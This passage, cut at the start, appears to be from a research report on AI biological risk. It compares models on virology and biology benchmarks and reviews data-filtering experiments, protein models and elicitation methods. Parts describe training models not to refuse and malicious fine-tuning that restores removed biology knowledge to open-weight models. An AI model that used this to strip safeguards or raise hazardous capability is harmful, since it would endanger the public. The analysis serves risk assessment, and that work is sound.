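| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 86.4% | 27.3% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 | 83.2% | 25.7% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 12.5% |

The smallest model comes last on four of the five tests, but the other three rank almost in reverse order of size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a quarter of Qwen3-Coder's parameters but scores 15 points higher on VCT. On BioLP-Bench, CWM beats Qwen3-Coder, which is 15 times its size, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

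Training and test settings probably explain much of this. Qwen3-Coder specialises in programming and answers without a long reasoning stage, while Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting. Qwen3-Coder is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 35 billion parameters per token, about as many as CWM has in total. Qwen3-Coder and CWM score within two points of each other on VCT and HPCT. Qwen3-Coder does better on WMDP-Bio, which mostly tests factual knowledge. This fits Bojie Li's finding that knowledge correlates more closely with total parameters than with active ones.

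*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind its own closed frontier model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

The newest open-weight models have similar scores on biology benchmarks. Reflection AI tested 13 of them, including its own Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. Inkling 1T, which is about twice as large, scored 55.5% to Beam's 52.0% on the text-only part of a revised VCT, and 51.8% to 48.5% on MBCT. These tests have 107 and 200 questions, so the scores have margins of error of about 10 and 7 points, and the differences could easily be due to chance. On HPCT, Beam scored highest with 61%, and the lowest-scoring model got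 48.3%, well above the human reference of 31%.

OpenAI does not publish the parameter counts of its closed models, but it sells them in tiers. All three tiers of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and the cheapest, Luna) passed the 31% mark that OpenAI uses for virology troubleshooting. Terra scored higher than Sol on the tacit-knowledge set, but the difference means little because the set has only 60 questions, each worth 1.7 percentage points.

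*BioStudyBench* (2026) found a clearer gap between tiers. Its 25 tasks come from biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended, and a model passes a task if its answer agrees with the study's result. The models tried each task first from prior knowledge alone, then with the study's data and software tools.

| Model | Prior knowledge only | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% |
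| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% |

Luna did much better with data and tools than Astra did without them. Giving both models the same help narrowed the gap in pass rates from 27 points to 20, but Luna still failed about five times as often as Astra. The questions are ordinary research questions with no hazardous content.

### Release date and reasoning

Large models in these comparisons are often newer, or reason for longer, than the small ones. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) helps separate the effect of size from these differences because it covers several sizes and generations of model from the same developers. The lab tested 18 models, including open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The table gives some of its results on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA that covers physics and chemistry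 as well as biology.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Without reasoning mode | With reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 | 25.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 70 | 45.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 | 54.4% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 7 | 34.3% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 72 | 52.0% | – |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 8 | 44.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 32 | 53.5% | 68.2% |

Within each family, larger models score higher. In Qwen 2.5, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 18 points. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 adds about 11 points, and switching on the newer model's reasoning mode adds another 13. Together, the newer generation and reasoning mode raised the score more than a tenfold increase in size did, and they put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of one with 405 billion parameters.

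The lab's results were different on MMLU-Pro, which it used to test knowledge. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 55.4%, slightly below the 56.2% of its 7-billion-parameter predecessor. The 32-billion-parameter models from the two generations were also almost level, at 69.3% and 68.6%. Bojie Li's results on factual knowledge would predict this similarity. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 72.1%, so a model can make up for some of its missing knowledge by working an answer out.

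The lab sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for biological risk. No model reached the red zone, but the lab could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone, where it calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. It thought any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling and closer assessment.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

If a closed model passes a biological-risk threshold, the lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly the time before anyone can download a model that scores as well. Most estimates of this lag use general benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* uses the same figure when it discusses safeguards on closed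 models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a looser estimate, less than a year.

Open models probably lag closed ones by more than four months. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, points out that Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the old frontier in just 5% of resampled results. Companies also hold back some of their most capable closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

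SecureBio's tests allow a rough estimate for biology. The last column shows the best score among the 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's November report.

| Test | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 56.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 68.4% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 68.3% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

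On general molecular biology, the open models had passed GPT-5.5's April score and nearly matched Sol. On the other two tests, they were still below GPT-5.5's April score in November, which suggests a lag of at least seven months. The gap was widest on World-Class Biology, the test of rare knowledge, where size should matter most.

These comparisons are imprecise because the test conditions differed. Reflection AI used three open-weight models to grade World-Class Biology and took its HPCT questions from a July release that came after SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5. SecureBio's own scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology range from 53.2% for the pre-release version to 59.7% in a later comparison.

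Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag for models that run on a single gaming graphics card is also based on general benchmarks. The lag may be longer in real use, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. Qwen3.8 27B gives some idea of how such a model performs in biology. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a high-end gaming card. On BioStudyBench, it matched GPT-6 Luna when both relied on prior knowledge alone, but scored 19 points lower when both had data and tools.

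### From scores to danger

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests for Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. By June 2025, leading models had saturated most of the public benchmarks, meaning their scores were so high that they showed little difference between the models. The main exception was VCT.

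Saturation makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. The four models in Meta's report differ by 8 points on WMDP-Bio but by 17 on VCT. OpenAI now suspects saturation in TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge set, where GPT-5.6 scored below GPT-5.5, though it thinks the drop could also be noise.

Faulty questions have a similar effect. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows everything scores 90%, while a weak model loses much less because it would have missed many of those questions anyway. SecureBio has found a few cases in which models consistently disagree with VCT's answer key. The key records what a few virologists agreed on, and it becomes a less reliable measure as models surpass individual experts.

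Models are especially likely to have seen WMDP-Bio's questions in training, because the benchmark is public. OpenAI has not published the tacit-knowledge set, and the protocols in TroubleshootingBench are not available online. A small model that does well on public questions should have to repeat the result on private ones before anyone concludes that it has caught up with larger models.

Some benchmarks also reflect real work poorly. Ho and Berg think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. They doubt that ProtocolQA's artificial errors are much like the ones people make, and note that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct published protocol. They consider VCT much more informative because it deals with practical problems whose answers are hard to find.

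Even VCT tests only what a model can put into words. Sceptics of AI-related biological risk argue that the main obstacles are physical skill, which people learn by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg accept that the tests barely cover either. However, they think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, because virologists do not seem to rank it well above other obstacles and some tacit knowledge is not physical. They also report the counterargument that many people already have access to a laboratory.

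Comparing models from different companies was also difficult, because developers rarely ran one another's private tests. SecureBio has since published a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, all tested with identical configurations. This makes the scores easier to compare but does not show how well they predict harm. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score below older ones in the same family only because they refuse more questions.

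Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Like OpenAI, they treated a low score as more informative than a high one. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

I think that reasoning is sound, and it applies to small models too. On VCT's text-only questions, gpt-oss-120b scored nearly twice as high as the human experts. Its developer could not cite that result as evidence of low risk, regardless of the model's size.

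SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question. SecureBio expects dangerous capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear threshold. Turner (2026) reviews the same question in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, along with human trials, training-data experiments and developers' safety frameworks.

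## Experiments that change the training data

The models in the benchmark tables differ in size, age, design and training text, so a gap between two scores has several possible causes. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers can train two models with the same number of parameters and the same training compute on different text. If one then knows much less biology, the difference in text is the cause. Several groups have run experiments like this since 2025, mainly to find out whether a developer can keep a model from learning hazardous biology.

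### How pretraining data filtering works

Pretraining data filtering means removing text about a chosen subject before training a model. People can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so a program scores each one by how likely it is to cover the subject, and the developer removes every document that scores above a cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more hazardous text but also more ordinary biology. The developer then trains a model from scratch on the remaining text. A proper experiment also needs a control model trained on the full text.

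The filter may not have to catch every mention of a dangerous fact, because Kandpal and colleagues showed that models rarely learn facts that few documents mention. Deciding what to remove is harder, because the same paper can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker. Anthropic warned in 2026 that some abilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method could separate them cleanly.

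### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most fully documented of these experiments. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens: 500 billion of web text, then 50 billion in a final stage with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer text. The rule of thumb from the introduction gives the training compute:

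6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens, so neither parameter count nor training compute distinguishes them.

The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The "strong" version dropped every flagged document. In the "weak" version, a small language model checked the flagged documents and put back the ones it judged harmless. In the researchers' tests, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but in the more varied of the two test sets, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even with the language model's check, filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

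To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues had to fix flaws in WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice benchmark. A model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, and three other language models could all answer 405 of its questions without seeing the question. The researchers removed those 405 questions and kept 868. They also made a 1,076-question version that didn't show the model the four options together. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

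| Filter | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Strong, then weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

With the options shown, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above it, so the filters removed a little under half of the knowledge this test could detect. With the options hidden, the filtered models did not do measurably better than guessing, since luck alone can move a score on 1,076 questions by about 2.6 points either way.

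General ability, measured as the average of four tests of exam knowledge, common sense and reading, hardly changed. The apparent gain in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model guesses the final word of a passage. But the strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points.

The filtered models might have scored badly because they had seen fewer exam-style biology questions and were less used to the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training one filtered model and the unfiltered one on nearly 100,000 extra practice documents, with the hazardous biology removed. Both models gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model did know less.

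The group also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the removed papers with false information, then added the altered versions to the final stage of training. They expected this to lower scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, even the repaired benchmark partly measures test-taking skill.

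Filtering had much less effect when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. The filtered models lacked stored facts but could still read and apply a text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases because a person with the same search tool could find the text without it. This argument is less reassuring when the user is a novice, who may find a paper but not understand it.

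The filtered models also resisted further training on the removed subject more than ten times longer than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. But O'Brien later wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

All of these models were weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, a score far below those of the open-weight models in Meta's comparison. None of the *Deep Ignorance* models could process images or had gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The experiment shows that removing under a tenth of the documents can erase much of a small model's knowledge of a subject, but it doesn't show how the same filtering would affect a much larger model.

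### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in the same month, describes a similar experiment. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on text with material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. They call the models medium-sized but don't give the parameter count or the share of text removed.

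On weapons-related questions from WMDP, filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction, which is the share of the above-chance score that disappeared:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The same calculation for *Deep Ignorance* gives 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the mixed one with the options shown. The two groups used different sets of questions, and Anthropic's covered non-biological weapons too, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. In absolute terms Anthropic's effect is small, partly because its unfiltered model scored low to begin with. Scores for general knowledge, prose, code and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Mathematics results were noisier, rising at some cut-offs and falling at others.

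Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well on a test set but fail on real training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at spotting hazardous documents in the test set, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a much smaller model. When they added Sonnet as a second step, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filtering. A language model had written the test documents, and the researchers think real web pages were too different from them. A developer who reports only its filter's accuracy has therefore not shown that the filter changed what the model learned.

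### gpt-oss and o4-mini

OpenAI reached a less encouraging result with a far more capable model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which is mostly about how dangerous gpt-oss could become if misused, reports that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. OpenAI had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). The researchers therefore expected o4-mini to do better at biology. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same material as for gpt-oss, and compared the two models.

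The expected gap did not appear, because the biology scores of gpt-oss were "not off trend" for a model of its general ability. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no easy benefit. On the positive side, they thought an attacker might not gain much by giving gpt-oss the missing biology text.

This comparison of two finished models cannot isolate the effect of the missing data. A controlled experiment would have trained gpt-oss twice, with and without the cut. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size, and the two models may differ in design, training time and the rest of their training text. Any of these differences could have lowered o4-mini's biology scores or raised those of gpt-oss enough to hide an effect. Matching the models on GPQA would also hide part of any loss in biology ability, because GPQA includes biology questions and the loss would have lowered gpt-oss's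 score on it too.

### Why the findings may differ

The developers differed most obviously in how much text they removed. Suppose 200 documents in the training text state a particular fact. Cutting the collection in half leaves about 100 of them. A filter that catches 98%, as the *Deep Ignorance* word list did in tests, leaves 4. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on knowledge storage, a model shown each fact a tenth as often could store half as much, so showing each fact half as often should have a much smaller effect. OpenAI's result is about what one would expect from such a mild intervention.

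gpt-oss had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it at its highest reasoning setting. The *Deep Ignorance* models had neither advantage. Reasoning can make up for some missing knowledge, and OpenAI's tests rely heavily on working out why an experiment failed, which a model can sometimes do from general principles. Later training can also put knowledge back if it includes material on the removed subject, for example in text written by a larger, unfiltered model.

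In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective, and infer that success may depend on details of implementation. "Ineffective" is a little strong, since OpenAI's comparison tested only a halving. They also note that developers often do not say how much they filtered, which makes exact comparisons difficult. Several of these researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they had a stake in explaining the difference.

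How well filtering works may also depend on the breadth of the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, filters have worked when they covered a whole field of science or engineering and have failed on niche topics and on general tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction between broad domains of knowledge and narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, while rude language doesn't require any particular knowledge.

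### Filtering as models grow

It is unclear whether filtering becomes easier or harder as models get larger. Larger models need fewer examples to learn a fact, so the few documents that slip past a filter might be enough. But a larger model would also learn more from the filtered text, so removing that text could make a bigger difference.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little dangerous ability to measure, so the researchers removed medicine and tried to preserve biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them.

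They expressed the damage as lost compute. With whole-document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. With the finer method, it did only as well as one trained with one seven-thousandth. The gap grew with every increase in model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

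These figures are the most direct evidence on whether training text can matter more than size. On the removed subject, filtering the data offset a several-thousandfold difference in compute. The exact number is uncertain because it is larger than the whole range of compute in the experiment, so it probably relies on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models. The models were also far smaller than those that developers worry about. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models will need increasingly thorough filters, and whether a dangerous ability could emerge from text that every filter would pass as harmless.

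### What biological AI models do

Training data matters in a different way for biological AI models, which learn mainly from biological data instead of ordinary text. Many of them work much like language models. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters. The model trains on millions of these strings with some letters hidden and learns to fill them in. To do this well, it has to learn which combinations occur in nature and which changes a protein can tolerate.

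*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what such models can do. Some predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, or the effect of changing one letter of a sequence. Others generate new sequences. One model designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. Models trained on DNA can write sequences as long as a small genome. Drug and vaccine researchers use these abilities every day, but the same predictions could help someone alter a harmful organism.

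Chan and colleagues warn against treating all of these abilities as equally worrying. Predicting a protein's shape is very different from designing an organism that can live, and a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous. They know of no published study in which an AI system designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed that it worked.

### How large they are

Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 AI models in biology, most of them released since September 2024. About half of the models design proteins or small drug-like molecules. The survey also includes general language models that developers use for biology, and these are much larger than the specialised models.

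| | Published figures for specialised models |
|---|---|
| Typical size | Tens of millions to a few billion parameters |
| Evo 2, a DNA model | 40 billion parameters |
| Largest xTrimo model | 100 billion parameters |
| Training compute, where reported | 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP |

Training compute ranges from about a day on a single graphics chip to a run costing millions of dollars, though only a small subset of the models have compute estimates. The largest specialised runs use about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading language models. A small model with 100 million parameters takes up 200 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter and runs on an ordinary laptop.

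According to Epoch AI, progress in these models seems to depend more on how much good data exists than on compute. It suspects that compute matters even less for abilities that someone could misuse. About a fifth of the models are adapted from an existing one, so their developers did only a fraction of the training behind them. Universities build most of the models. Documented safeguards exist for 95% of the leading language models but only 1.4% of the other models.

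### Filtering biological data

Some developers of biological models leave certain viruses' sequences out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested how well this works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, and gave every model the same number of training tokens.

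In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and their rankings were compared with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table shows how much the correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Gain with size, all data | Gain with size, viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
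| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Without viral proteins in the training data, making the model 375 times larger brought only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but nearly all of the usual improvement on other proteins. Extra parameters helped a model mainly with the kinds of protein in its training data. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's result for medical text. In both cases, the unfiltered models improved quickly with size and the filtered ones fell further behind.

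The test measures prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such scores to the ability to cause harm. To limit costs, they trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also trained the models for less time than the originals they are based on. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened the gap.

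The protection does not last if someone can train the model further. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training could restore nearly all of the performance their filtered models had lost. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a test framework called BioRiskEval and found that knowledge excluded from a biological model's training data was partly present in the model anyway and could sometimes be recovered. Leaving data out of an open-weight biological model's training is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding ability, even when its first test scores are low.

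### What text-model size says about biological models

The scaling studies measured how ability changes with size in models trained on text, and there is little reason to expect the same numbers to hold for proteins or DNA. A model with 3 billion parameters is large for a protein model but small for a language model. That protein model may predict the effect of a mutation far better than a language model a hundred times larger, yet be unable to answer questions in English. Their losses can't be compared either, because predicting a missing amino acid is a different problem from predicting the next word.

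A compute threshold for general models will therefore miss nearly all biological ones. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many harmless language models, which is one reason a government might set a separate limit for models trained on biological sequences. Even then, the government could tell little from a model's compute about what it had learned. Maiwald's filtered and unfiltered models used the same compute at each size and differed mainly in what they had learned about viruses.

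The two kinds of model also matter for different thresholds. A biological model that ranks protein sequences does not provide instructions for doing an experiment, so on its own it offers little to the beginners described in OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's CB-1. It is more relevant to thresholds for novel weapons, such as CB-2, which concern users who already have a capable team.

Language models can narrow this difference by operating the specialised tools. Chan and colleagues describe systems in which a language model plans a task, runs biological software and acts on the results, and they note that such a system can do more than the language model alone. The language model's size is some guide to what the system can do, since larger and newer language models are generally better at planning and using software, as the BioStudyBench results suggest. But an evaluator cannot tell from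 its size which biological models it can call on or what data they were trained on, so testing the language model by itself can miss much of what the combined system can do.

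## Elicitation experiments: how testing effort changes the estimate

Testers can get better results from a language model, without building a new one, by connecting it to specialised software, letting it reason for longer, stopping it from refusing, or training it a little further. Any of these can change the model's score a great deal while its number of parameters stays the same. A comparison of a small model with a large one therefore depends partly on how hard the testers worked on each.

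### Why a score is normally a lower bound

The elicitation gap from the introduction is a simple subtraction:

elicitation gap = best reachable score − measured score

Testers know the score a model achieved, but not the highest score it could achieve. If extra work raises a score from 45% to 60%, they learn that the first score was at least 15 points below what the model could do, but not how much of the gap remains. A sound test shows that the model can do at least this well, which is why OpenAI describes the evaluations in its GPT-5.6 card as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". OpenAI says that more prompting, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out more.

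However, a score can sometimes overstate a model's true ability. The model may have seen the questions in training, or the grader may accept wrong answers. A tester who runs a test many times and reports only the best run can also get too high a score through luck.

What "best reachable" should include is also debatable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves "elicitation" for training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and uses "creation" for training that extends what it can do. The same training method can have either effect. The distinction matters for a closed model if its users can write prompts but cannot retrain it. It matters much less for an open-weight model, because an attacker can teach the model a missing skill and end up with the same dangerous system as if the skill had already been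 there.

### Where the gains come from

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several kinds of elicitation technique. Testers can word the prompt differently, give the model tools such as internet access, or generate several answers and choose the best. They can also run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that guides it through a task in stages, or have several copies criticise one another's work. The institute warns that weak elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could achieve.

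These gains are hard to compare because each technique helps with different tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts each gain into the extra training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques it reviews were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than 20-fold. When a technique required further training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

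A 70-billion-parameter model takes ten times as much compute to train as a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text. A technique equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute could therefore make the smaller model roughly as capable as the larger one, provided that nobody applied it to the larger model too. Davidson and colleagues collected results from other people's experiments, mostly on general tasks, so their figures may not hold for biology. The UK institute also mentions gains equal to between 5 and 20 times more compute, but it is citing existing research and may be referring to the same results.

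The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on one software engineering benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024. Until then, the newest models with a minimal scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best scaffolded system. The gap between the best and minimal scaffolds has since narrowed, though the institute cannot tell whether scaffolds have become less useful or the benchmark has become too easy. It also says its tests may generally underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities.

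Several small shortcomings in a test can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate this with nine aspects of a test, such as tools and reasoning settings. If a tester gets 95% of the possible performance on each aspect, and the losses multiply, the result is

0.95^9 ≈ 63%

of what the model can do. At 90% on each, it is 39%. Real losses are not independent, and strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another, so the calculation only shows how quickly modest losses can accumulate.

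Readers of published research often cannot tell how large these losses were. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Of the papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether reasoning was switched on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Many researchers had also tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so their audit does not show how many conclusions would change. But reasoning mode made a large difference in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, and readers cannot interpret a low score if the paper omits this setting. OpenAI avoids the problem in the GPT-5.6 card by plotting results at different levels of reasoning effort.

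### How to count a refusal

Whether a model appears to match human experts can depend on how testers score refusals. In OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right, compared with an expert baseline of 80%. OpenAI reports both scores to avoid underestimating its models. It treats "safe completions", cautious replies that do not fully answer the question, the same way as refusals.

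The two figures imply that GPT-5.4 declined to answer fully on 18.8% of the questions. Each question has four options, so a reader can calculate what the model would have scored under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the declined questions | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|
| All wrong | 65% |
| Right as often as a random guess | 69.7% |
| Right as often as the questions it answered | 80.0% |
| All right | 83.8% |

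The third row comes from dividing the 65% of questions GPT-5.4 got right by the 81.2% it answered. If it were equally accurate on the questions it didn't answer, it would score about 80%, level with the experts.

The 83.8% is an upper adjustment because it counts every question the model declined as correct. GPT-5.4 was wrong on about one in five of the questions it did answer, so it would probably have missed some of the declined ones too. With more reasoning or a search tool, the model might still score above 83.8% by correcting some of the wrong answers that the adjustment left unchanged.

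Counting refusals as successes makes sense when a developer is deciding on safeguards, because it errs on the side of caution. But it is a poor way to rank models, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex pass the experts' baseline only with this adjustment. Among the GPT-5.6 models, part of Terra's lead over Sol on this test could come from Terra refusing more often.

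### When the helpful-only version scores lower

A better solution is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches to elicitation: prompting a helpful-only model and training a model for the particular dangerous task. The first is more convenient because the developer can use one helpful-only model for many tests.

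OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests by SecureBio in which the helpful-only version often scored lower than the ordinary one, though one would expect it to score at least as high. The table gives average scores over ten runs for both versions of two OpenAI models.

| Test | GPT-5, ordinary | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, ordinary | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | – |
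| VCT, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| HPCT | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| MBCT | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

On HPCT, which covers work with worrying pathogens, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored almost 11 points lower. The standard deviation between runs was about 3 points for each version, so chance variation does not explain the drop. The helpful-only o3 scored 12 points lower on the same test.

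SecureBio found that refusals on these benchmarks were rare or absent, so a helpful-only version had little to gain. Training a model not to refuse may also have slightly damaged its other abilities. The ordinary GPT-5 was a snapshot from 13 July and the helpful-only version was from 26 July, so other changes during development may also have affected the results. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of removing refusals.

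On the longer tasks in SecureBio's agent and long-form evaluations, however, the ordinary GPT-5 refused every prompt, so its score did not measure its ability. The helpful-only version attempted the tasks and did about as well as the helpful-only o3, but testing that version alone would have underestimated the model on HPCT. The safest course is to run both versions and use the higher score for each test, though picking the higher of two noisy scores biases the estimate slightly upward.

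### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The developer of an open-weight model also has to consider what other people might do to it after release. This was the main subject of the gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues, cited in the previous section for its comparison of filtered training data. OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to find out how capable at biology a determined attacker could make it. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

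The imagined attacker had machine learning skills, a good reinforcement learning system, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI made one version that did not refuse requests, and gave another further training on biology tasks, with access to a web browser. It did not release either version.

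These assumptions describe someone far more capable than the novice in OpenAI's High threshold. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice would have, so they treat the results as closer to an upper bound on the help a novice could get. But a novice might not have to do this work, because a skilled group could retrain an open-weight model and publish it for anyone to download.

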